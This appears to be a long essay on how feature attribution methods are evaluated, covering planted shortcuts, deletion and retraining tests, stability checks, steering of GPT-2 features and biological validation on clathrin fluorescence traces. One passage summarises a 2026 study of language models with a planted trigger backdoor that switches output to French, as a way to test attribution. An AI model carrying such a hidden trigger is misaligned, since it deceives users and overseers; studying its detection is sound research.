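Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted tokens (words or pieces of words) that never occur in the original texts. They used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and they tried three kinds of shortcut:

- a single token gives away the label;
- the token gives away the label only if another special token is also present;
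- two tokens appear together, and their order gives away the label.

They enlarged each dataset by 20% by adding planted examples. For two-token shortcuts, they also put one token by itself into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a model couldn't succeed by spotting either token alone.

The researchers confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut by using a test set in which only the planted tokens could predict the label. Every LSTM and BERT model trained on the mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate on this set, while models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

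The main measure is precision, the fraction of the highest-scoring tokens that were planted. If a shortcut has two tokens and a method ranks only one of them in the top two, the method's precision is 0.5. The table shows the results for short film reviews.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
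| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The ranking depends on both the model and the shortcut. The size of the gradient is almost perfect on BERT but finds only about one of the two tokens on the LSTM. Gradient times input does well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. With a single planted token, all four methods look excellent on the LSTM, so that test alone would not reveal how much worse the gradient is at finding pairs. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

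Small choices in the calculation matter just as much. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, so each token has a list of gradients that must be reduced to one score. If the gradients are 3 and −3, their mean is 0, but their overall size (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 4.2. On BERT, using the mean lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline made a similar difference. For a single token in long reviews, precision on BERT was 0.99 when the baseline was the symbol BERT uses for a hidden word, 0.59 with a baseline of zero, and 0.28 with padding.

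Bastings and colleagues recommend the size of the gradient for checking whether a simple combination of tokens decides BERT's predictions. This is reasonable for finding a shortcut, but the size has no sign, so it can't show which class a token favours. They trained each model only once, and their shortcuts always determine the label. Real shortcuts are usually only partly reliable, so a model will mix them with other evidence.

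### Artifacts in photographs

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images of pairs of similar bird species after replacing the labels with random ones. In the positive class, they blurred part of each image, changed its brightness or hue, added noise, or stamped a watermark on it. They then analysed the 70% of networks that were more than 95% accurate.

These networks could use almost nothing outside the altered region, so nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside it. SHAP did best of the five methods, but on average it put only 69% there. A random heatmap would have put about 40% there, because the regions covered 40% of the picture on average.

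The methods were often better at marking a watermark than at marking the place where one was missing, so a heatmap could mislead someone about why a network had made a negative prediction. The share of attribution in the altered region should have risen as the networks became more accurate during training, but it rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also did worse when the watermark was harder to see, which is when people need the most help.

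In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues left the labels partly predictable from the birds. Shapley values then give a minimum for the share of attribution the artifact should receive. If $r = 0.8$, the bird alone gives at most 80% accuracy. For a network that is always right, adding the artifact first raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and adding it after the bird raises accuracy from at most 80% to 100%. The artifact's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, which is at least 35 of the 50 points gained, or 70%. In general, the minimum share is $1.5 - r$. The share SHAP gave the artifact fell clearly as $r$ rose for watermarks, but not for the other artifacts, even though SHAP approximates Shapley values.

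The expected answer may be flawed for some of these artifacts. To judge whether a region is unusually dark or blurred, a network may compare it with the rest of the picture. The surroundings would then be a suppressor variable, unrelated to the label but useful for interpreting the altered region, and a faithful method would give them some of the attribution. A network doesn't need this comparison to detect a watermark, so the watermark results are more trustworthy.

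The same researchers ran a similar test on attention weights, which some people read as attributions. They gave beer reviews random labels, changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, and trained an LSTM with an attention layer. Because the labels were random, the LSTM must have relied on the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. One likely reason is that the LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before the attention layer, so the network can get information about an article by attending to the word beside it. Even if the weights correctly show where the network attends, they don't show which words it uses.

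### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all of these tests, the researchers knew where to look, but the engineer who inherits the pneumonia network doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the engineer's situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

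To check whether a network used the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the shortcut's class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut. They then compared heatmaps by SSIM, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays.

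| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, against the correct heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| The same for blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal networks on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against the heatmap that would be correct for a spurious one | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

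The methods can mark a visible tag when the user has images that contain it. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the original weight test, does this best. The blur results are much worse but less certain, because a table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

The third row represents a user who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps wouldn't alert this user to the problem. For three of the methods, however, the heatmaps of the two networks are only weakly similar. The measure doesn't show how much the heatmaps of two normal networks would differ after separate training. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Even if the heatmaps do contain signs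 of a shortcut, a user with only one network has nothing to compare them with and may not be able to see those signs.

The restriction to images without the tag is also rather strict. An engineer sampling X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data would probably see some with the tag and might notice a highlighted corner.

The false alarms in the last row would then become a problem, because the methods also tend to highlight the tag for networks that don't use it. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network's heatmaps were closer to the "only the tag" picture than the spurious network's were (SSIM of 0.76 against 0.71). These scores may exaggerate the problem, since that picture is mostly blank and SSIM is higher when a heatmap is blank in the same places. Still, a highlighted tag seems to be only weak evidence that the network relies on it.

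Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating of a spurious network was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps may have raised some doubts, but not enough for people to reject the network. Both medians were the same with a warning. The only group to reject the network, with a median of 2, received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user names.

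Attributions therefore seem to work best for confirming a visible shortcut that the user already suspects. They are also least necessary then because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a user who suspects a watermark can compare the network's predictions with and without it.

### Planted triggers in language models

The rankings above come from LSTMs, BERT and image networks. Two papers from 2026 test attributions for the internal features of language models, but neither repeats the older comparisons. The order of the methods changed between the LSTM and BERT, so it may change again with newer models.

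*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with a planted backdoor that makes them continue in French when the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers use gradients to score the model's internal features, then remove or amplify features to see which control the behaviour. They find that a feature in a late layer can score highly because it helps to produce the French words, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor. In a run at layer 31, for example, three features ranked in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. The scores might correctly describe the last step of writing French but reveal little about how the model recognises the trigger.

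*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares scores for 116 internal features with the effect of amplifying or suppressing each one, rather than with a planted answer. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect was only about 0.26 to 0.28. The sign of the score did not significantly agree with whether the feature pushed the output up or down. This fits the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that the sign of such a score doesn't reliably show whether a small change to the feature will raise or lower the output.

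## Deleting or disturbing the input

Planted features give researchers a known answer, but only for models trained on altered data. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that a model may behave very differently on examples with a planted shortcut than on ordinary ones. For an ordinary model, researchers usually delete the features that an attribution marks as important and measure how far the prediction falls. This test takes little computation and doesn't require knowing the correct scores, but the prediction can fall for reasons unrelated to the attribution.

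### Deletion and insertion

A deletion curve records the model's output as features disappear one after another, the most important first. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual summary, the area over the curve:

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left[ f(x) - f(x^{(k)}) \right],$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ deletions and $L$ is the number of deletions. Researchers then average over many inputs. A faithful attribution should make the output fall quickly, which gives a large area. If they delete the least important features first, a small area is better. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and puts features back, the most important first, so the output should rise quickly.

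For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, propose two measures. If $r$ is the set of words an attribution marks as important and $m$ is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing, because a lower value means that the words are more nearly sufficient.)

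Suppose a sentiment model gives "A slow but wonderful film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One attribution marks "wonderful" and another marks "film".

| Marked word | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The first attribution is better on both measures. Its sufficiency is negative because "wonderful" alone makes the model more confident than the whole sentence does, since the sentence also contains "slow". If the first attribution ranks "but" second, and deleting both words lowers the probability to 0.25, the area after two deletions is $(0.60 + 0.65)/3$, or about 0.42.

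To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. These are their results for film reviews and for FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against a text.

| Scores from | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
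| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

The random row is the baseline for the others. On FEVER, attention is hardly better than random numbers. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the evidence people had marked but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, so the most plausible scores were not the most faithful by this measure. LIME's lead is less impressive than it looks because LIME calculates its scores by masking words and measuring how the output changes, which is nearly the same procedure as the test.

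### Inputs the model has never seen

The sentence "A slow but film" and a photograph with thousands of grey pixels scattered over it are off-distribution inputs, meaning that they are unlike anything in the training data. The model's output for them may be close to arbitrary, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.30 could mean that the model relied on "wonderful", or only that it handles missing words badly.

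In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

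Their remedy is to remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Hooker and colleagues did this separately for the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They trained five networks for each setting.
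4. Compare the accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion.

The better the attribution, the lower the accuracy should be. These are the accuracy percentages after removing 90% of the pixels from photographs of objects (ImageNet), food (Food 101) and birds (Birdsnap).

| How they ranked the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
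| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random deletion. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did no better than random deletion.

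The main finding that standard methods are no better than random needs some qualification. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, so a pixel with a score of −5 came last even though the prediction depended heavily on it. When they ranked scores by size, ignoring sign, all three standard methods became slightly better than random. Guided Backpropagation was also slightly better than random on all three datasets when they removed only the top 10% of pixels, although they write that the standard methods were worse than random at every level of removal.

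ROAR also favours scores that form solid patches, because a network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't recover a whole missing object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two best-scoring methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that retrained networks kept their full accuracy on small photographs until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP had been removed. Smoothing the heatmaps of the paper's own method improved its result to the level of Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) finds a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in ROAR and a related benchmark called ROAD. Part of the gap between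 11% and 68% may therefore come from the texture of the heatmaps rather than their accuracy.

### A retrained model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test isn't the one the attributions describe. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR is therefore more an indication of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset, whereas deletion without retraining measures one particular model.

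For the pneumonia network, a faithful heatmap marks the printed code in the corner of the X-ray. If researchers cover the code on every X-ray and retrain, the new network can learn to use the lungs instead, and its accuracy may barely fall. ROAR would then give the heatmap a poor score even though it is faithful.

A large fall in accuracy is reasonable evidence that the original network relied on some of the deleted pixels, while the lack of a fall is ambiguous. If the original network had used none of those pixels, a new one could in principle learn the same rule from the pixels that remain, and accuracy would not fall much.

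I think the simulation Hooker and colleagues use to defend retraining illustrates the objection to it. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried any signal about the label, and deliberately ranked the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly as they deleted those 12 without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they reached the four informative features. They conclude that ordinary deletion wrongly makes the worst possible ranking look good. But all 16 features also contained a shared disturbance much larger than the signal, so the 12 were suppressor variables, like $x_2$ in $f = x_1 - x_2$. A model trained on all 16 can use them to cancel the disturbance, and it would fail without them. Ordinary deletion therefore arguably gave the right result for that model, even though ROAR correctly showed that the information about the label was in the other four features.

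The same distinction applies to methods that create heatmaps by learning which pixels to mask. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained some masks against one fixed classifier and others against a pool of classifiers that they kept retraining on masked images. The masks trained against the pool generally matched the objects in the photographs better, but Phang and colleagues warn that these masks may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier, because they mark everything that any classifier might use.

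### When two features contain the same information

Let $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, with the input $(1, 1)$ and a baseline of zero. Deleting either feature leaves the output at 1, but deleting both takes it to 0. Occlusion therefore gives each feature a score of 0. For the Shapley value, whichever feature arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

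Deletion can't determine which scores are right. An attribution that marks only $x_1$ has a comprehensiveness and a sufficiency of 0, which looks like complete failure on the first measure and complete success on the second. The deletion curve is also the same whichever feature is removed first. Scores of 0 match the effect of removing either feature alone, while scores of one half correctly divide the effect of removing both.

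Redundancy also affects ROAR. Madsen and colleagues use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an attribution marks "great" as important, and they mask that word and retrain, the new model can still get the sentiment from "liked", so accuracy stays high even though the attribution was faithful.

Recursive ROAR addresses this by recomputing the attribution after each round of retraining. Once "great" has been removed, a faithful method should mark "liked" in the new model, and the next round removes that too. Each removed word is replaced with a mask symbol instead of being cut out, because text length can itself be informative. On the simulated data with 16 features, Recursive ROAR removed features in the ideal order and ordinary ROAR did not. On diabetes patients' medical records, which contain many repetitions, only the recursive version could show that gradients were faithful.

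Madsen and colleagues tested attention, gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on eight datasets, using an LSTM with attention and RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT. No method was consistently best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and was rarely worth the extra computation. These results help in choosing a method, but each round of retraining produces a model less like the one originally being studied. The procedure is also impractical for slow methods such as SHAP and for large language models, which are difficult to retrain.

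A later paper by Madsen and others, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), avoids this problem by including masked texts in the fine-tuning, so that masked inputs are no longer off-distribution. It reports no loss of performance. Researchers can then test the effect of deleting words on the same model that people will use. Ordinary fine-tuning does not prepare models well for masked inputs. With every word masked, such models can do worse than always guessing the most common class, although a model that only lacked information should at least match that guess.

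This seems to me the best repair because it tests the right model. But it doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way, and the masks an attribution method chooses may still differ from those used in training.

### How far the measures agree

Tomsett and colleagues checked whether the measures themselves were reliable. They used 10,000 test images and one network, which classified small photographs with 86% accuracy. They compared gradients, gradient times input, SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) and an edge detector.

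The ranking of the methods depended on details that papers often don't justify. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most important pixels first, gradient times input did best if they replaced pixels with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they used random colours. When they deleted the least important pixels first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition best and gradient times input last.

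They suggest two reasons for the reversal. First, an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, which the network can lose without much harm. Second, SHAP and gradient times input give some pixels negative scores, so deletion begins with pixels that supposedly count against the class. Deleting them should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the output could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, the methods with negative scores did better than random.

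The measures also ranked the methods differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}},$$

which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. Some of this variation could be real, since one method may suit pictures of frogs and another pictures of trucks. Even so, a good average score says little about whether the heatmap for a particular image is faithful.

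Different measures agreed weakly too. One alternative deletes single pixels and correlates each pixel's score with the change in the output. Its correlation with the area for most-important-first deletion ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. The areas for the two deletion orders had correlations of 0.11 to 0.77, with the highest for SHAP. A good attribution has a large area in one order and a small area in the other, so these positive correlations indicate disagreement. This is likely because some predictions fall quickly whichever pixels are deleted, so the area depends partly on the image and not only on the attribution.

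Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one network don't show that the measures always fail. They recommend using several measures and repeating these reliability checks on the model in question.

### Small disturbances and stability

Researchers can also change an input slightly without changing the prediction, and check whether the attribution stays similar. Stability matters because users would struggle to act on a heatmap that moved from the lungs to the corner after an invisible change to the X-ray. Instability is also a security problem, and Sarpong and Commey's survey cites work in which attackers produced arbitrary attribution maps while hardly changing the prediction.

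But a useless attribution can be perfectly stable. A heatmap that gives every pixel the same score never changes, and the output of an edge detector changes very little.

A faithful attribution can also be unstable. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the inputs $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$ are almost identical and have the same output. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ for the first and $(0, 1)$ for the second, and both are correct because the output follows a different feature in each case. The Shapley values change only from $(0.51, 0.50)$ to $(0.50, 0.51)$, but they measure the effect of removing features altogether, so their stability does not make them a more accurate measure of what the gradient describes.

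Singh and colleagues used a harsher test to measure the stability of ACD, the method that builds a hierarchy of feature groups. They applied five kinds of adversarial attack, which make small changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it. They ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by when they entered the hierarchy, then correlated the rankings before and after the attack, averaging over 100 predictions per attack. The correlations ranged from 0.590 to 0.762 with a hierarchy built from CD scores, but only from 0.131 to 0.259 with one built from occlusion scores.

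Singh and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy captures fundamental features of the image and largely ignores spurious noise. The figures show that CD gives much more stable hierarchies than occlusion. But the attacks changed the predictions, so the network did not ignore the noise. If an attack makes the network mistake a 4 for a 9, a faithful attribution should show what changed. The hierarchy could still be faithful if the scores changed and the order of the pixels mostly didn't, but a correlation between orders can't show whether the scores changed.

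### Steering the internal features of a language model

Researchers can run similar tests inside a language model by changing one of its internal features and measuring the effect on the output. In the October 2026 preprint *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed do this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents one layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained a separate classifier, or probe, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe.

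They then steered the model by increasing one feature at a time and measured how much this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. As noted earlier, the sizes of the SHAP scores for a linear probe correlated only weakly with the sizes of these effects, at 0.256. With signs included, the correlation was −0.054. The probe's own weights predicted the direction of the effects much better, with a signed correlation of 0.410.

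The result for direction looks damning, but I don't think it tells us much about SHAP. For a linear probe, the averaged score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j \,(\text{mean in the scored reviews} - \text{mean in the background reviews}),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight. Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero, with a sign that depends mostly on chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and averages 0.49 in the scored reviews and 0.50 in the background, its score is −0.02. A different background sample with an average of 0.48 would make it +0.02. A direction correlation near zero is what we should expect here even though the scores describe the probe exactly. It therefore adds little support to the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues.

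Scores for individual reviews don't have this problem, but they still matched the measured effects only weakly. Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero in 100 reviews and compared the effects with the SHAP scores for the same reviews. Among active features, the average correlations for the linear probe were 0.202 for importance and 0.144 for direction. These figures may also be low because SHAP explained the probe, while the effects were measured on the language model. The probe may have learned to use features that GPT-2 hardly uses to predict the next word. A fairer test of SHAP would also measure the effect of each change on the probe, which would separate errors in the attribution from differences between the two models.

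The preprint also supports the earlier warning about relying on agreement between methods. With a small neural network as the probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated far more strongly with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited the reviews, adding a clause that expressed an opinion to some sentences and deleting the only opinion word from others. They then checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the internal features that the edit had changed than to other features. A changed feature outranked an unchanged one about 79% of the time after an addition, but only 52% of the time after a deletion, barely better than chance. They suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, with each change too slight to detect. Heatmaps had similar trouble with missing watermarks in the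 tests by Zhou and colleagues.

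## Comparing attributions with biology and medical findings

Deleting words or steering features shows how a model responds to a change. Biologists and doctors also need to know whether the features behind a prediction have biological or medical meaning. One way to find out is to compare an attribution with what specialists already know, but this is a real test only if some attributions would fail it.

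### From a video of a cell to a fluorescence trace

Cells take in most large molecules by clathrin-mediated endocytosis. Clathrin is a three-legged protein, and many copies join into a scaffold on the inside of the cell's outer membrane. The scaffold creates a patch 100 to 200 nanometres wide, where receptors holding the molecules collect. The patch curves inwards to form a pit, then pinches off as a vesicle, a small bubble that carries the molecules into the cell. Within seconds of the vesicle's release, the cell strips off the clathrin with help from the protein auxilin, as He, Song and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dynamics of Auxilin 1 and GAK in clathrin-mediated traffic*.

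Many clathrin patches fall apart before they become successful pits. Biologists call these patches abortive coats, and must distinguish them from successful pits to learn which proteins help a pit succeed. Abortive coats tend to be dimmer and shorter-lived, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *DASC, a sensitive classifier for measuring discrete early stages in clathrin-mediated endocytosis*, found that neither property is enough to identify them. They tracked more than 200,000 clathrin structures in each experimental condition. Most abortive coats lasted less than 20 seconds and pits most often lasted about 26 seconds, but the two groups overlapped in both lifetime and peak brightness.

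Wang and colleagues separated the two groups by small changes in brightness from one frame to the next. For a structure with brightness $i$ at time $t$, they define

$$D(i,t) = \ln \frac{\text{total probability of falling from } i \text{ to a lower level}}{\text{total probability of rising from a lower level to } i}.$$

A young structure mostly gains clathrin, so $D$ is negative. A mature pit gains and loses clathrin at about the same rate, so $D$ is close to zero. Because an abortive coat never matures, its average $D$ over the whole trace is clearly negative.

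Yu's group used data from the study by He and colleagues. In cells derived from a breast-cancer line, the biologists had attached a red fluorescent tag to clathrin and a green one to auxilin, and they took one image per second. Singh describes how software turned the videos into numbers:

1. Fit a bell-shaped curve to each spot of clathrin light.
2. If the fit is statistically significant, record the spot and follow it over time.
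3. Fit a curve at the same place in the auxilin images, whether or not a spot is visible there.
4. Record the height of each curve in every frame.

The result is a pair of fluorescence traces for each event, one for clathrin and one for auxilin.

### What the biologists accepted

Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, trained an LSTM on 2,936 clathrin traces, each 40 numbers long, and tested it on 1,005 others. The LSTM had to predict the average brightness of auxilin, which they treat as a sign that the pit succeeded. They then used CD to score parts of the traces. They write that the scores let experts confirm that the network used "reasonable features", such as the trace's maximum value and length. They don't report how many traces the experts examined, or whether any scores looked wrong.

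The LSTM's predictive accuracy was modest. It accounted for about 24% of the variation in auxilin brightness ($R^2 = 0.237$). A linear model using the largest coefficients of a standard wavelet transform, which describes a trace by its changes at different time scales, reached an $R^2$ of 0.197. The LSTM may still have been good at telling pits from abortive coats, because auxilin brightness may also vary a lot among successful pits. But Singh and colleagues themselves advise that external validation of an interpretation, such as an additional experiment, is especially important when accuracy isn't very high. Asking experts whether the scores look reasonable is a much weaker check.

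### Results that would have counted against the LSTM

Biologists had long used lifetime and peak brightness to pick out successful pits by hand, so the experts were likely to recognise and approve of these features. But they could also have taken the same scores as a bad sign, because Ha and colleagues wanted a network that would make such hand-made features unnecessary, and Wang and colleagues had found those features inadequate. If the experts would have approved of both familiar and new features, it is hard to see which scores they would have rejected.

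CD can also give the peak the highest score simply because it is the largest value. Suppose a network only averages the brightness, and a trace has the values 1, 2, 6 and 3. CD and gradient times input both give scores of 0.25, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.75, which add up to the average of 3. The peak scores highest even though the network treats every time point the same way, and an expert could easily conclude that the network had learned to look for peaks. Length is harder to judge because no single time point contains it, so the expert has to infer it from the pattern of scores over the whole trace.

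Several tests could have produced a result against the LSTM or against CD:

- Shuffle the auxilin values among the traces and train a new LSTM. If CD still favours the peak, the experts' agreement says little about what the original network learned.
- Raise the peak by one unit, then raise some other time point by one unit instead. If the prediction changes equally, the peak has no special role.
- Collect traces with similar peaks and lengths but different outcomes. If the LSTM can still predict auxilin, it must be using something else, and the experts' description of it is incomplete.

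Wang and colleagues give examples of roughly this kind of trace. They picked ten structures, some pits and some abortive coats, that all lasted between 10 and 25 seconds. The pits rose to a clear maximum and then faded, whereas the abortive coats were dimmer and more erratic. These examples suggest that the shape of a trace contains useful information beyond its length, but they don't show what the LSTM would have done, because they came from another cell line and Wang and colleagues sorted them with their own classifier.

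Auxilin arrives after the vesicle has formed and helps remove the clathrin, so the drop at the end of a clathrin trace is partly a result of the event the LSTM is predicting. High scores for that drop could be faithful to the network and agree with the biology without explaining why some pits succeed. To learn about that, researchers would have to train a network on only the early part of each trace, which is much harder because pits and abortive coats overlap most in their first 20 to 30 seconds.

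### How far auxilin indicates success

The LSTM can only be as informative about endocytosis as the auxilin signal. He et al. found no auxilins at pits that were still assembling, which supports using auxilin as a sign of success. But Wang et al. warn that auxilin and a related protein, GAK, also appear at short-lived pits that may be abortive, especially when researchers make the cells produce extra copies of them.

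*Dynamic early recruitment of GAK–Hsc70 regulates coated pit maturation* (2025) reports that GAK helps to remodel the clathrin scaffold while a pit is starting and stabilising. Mutations that stopped GAK from binding clathrin led to more abortive pits. Ha and colleagues used auxilin 1 rather than GAK, so these findings don't directly undermine their labels, but they are a reason for caution about treating this family of proteins as markers of the final step.

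Wang and colleagues consider the uptake of acid-sensitive cargo perhaps the clearest sign that a pit has succeeded, although measuring it requires a second label and a more complicated experiment. A follow-up experiment could test whether the features that CD found also predict uptake, and its result could contradict the experts.

The tags may also affect the data. Earlier imaging studies suggested that about half of endocytic events fail. *Machine-Learning-Based Analysis in Genome-Edited Cells Reveals the Efficiency of Clathrin-Mediated Endocytosis* argues that excess tagged protein and false sites may have distorted those estimates. A network trained on such data could learn a pattern that depends on the tagging, and an attribution could faithfully show that pattern.

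According to Yang et al. (2025), successful inward bending of the coat and the membrane under it is a key step in determining whether a pit is productive or abortive. A clathrin trace records brightness, not shape, so an attribution on it can at best identify a correlate of bending.

### Swapping parts of synapse images

For some images, experts have no expectations to compare an attribution with. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) studied electron microscope images of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, in fruit fly brains. A network can accurately predict from these images which chemical messenger a synapse releases, but human experts can't. Eckstein and colleagues therefore needed a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the heatmap.

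They first trained a cycle-GAN for each pair of classes. A cycle-GAN is a set of networks that learn to turn one kind of picture into another and back, without matched pairs. They used it to make a counterfactual for each image, a version of the same synapse altered to look as if it released a different messenger. They kept a counterfactual only if the classifier gave the new class a probability of at least 0.8.

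The test of an attribution then has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution and select the highest-scoring pixels.
2. Copy those pixels from the real image into the counterfactual, smoothing the edges of the copied area.
3. Run the classifier on this hybrid, and record how much the probability of the original class rises.
4. Repeat with more and more pixels, and take the area under the curve.

With $x_C$ for the counterfactual, $x_H(m)$ for the hybrid when the copied area is a fraction $m$ of the image, and $f_i$ for the probability of the original class, the score is

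$$\text{DAC} = \int_0^1 \left[ f_i(x_H(m)) - f_i(x_C) \right] dm.$$

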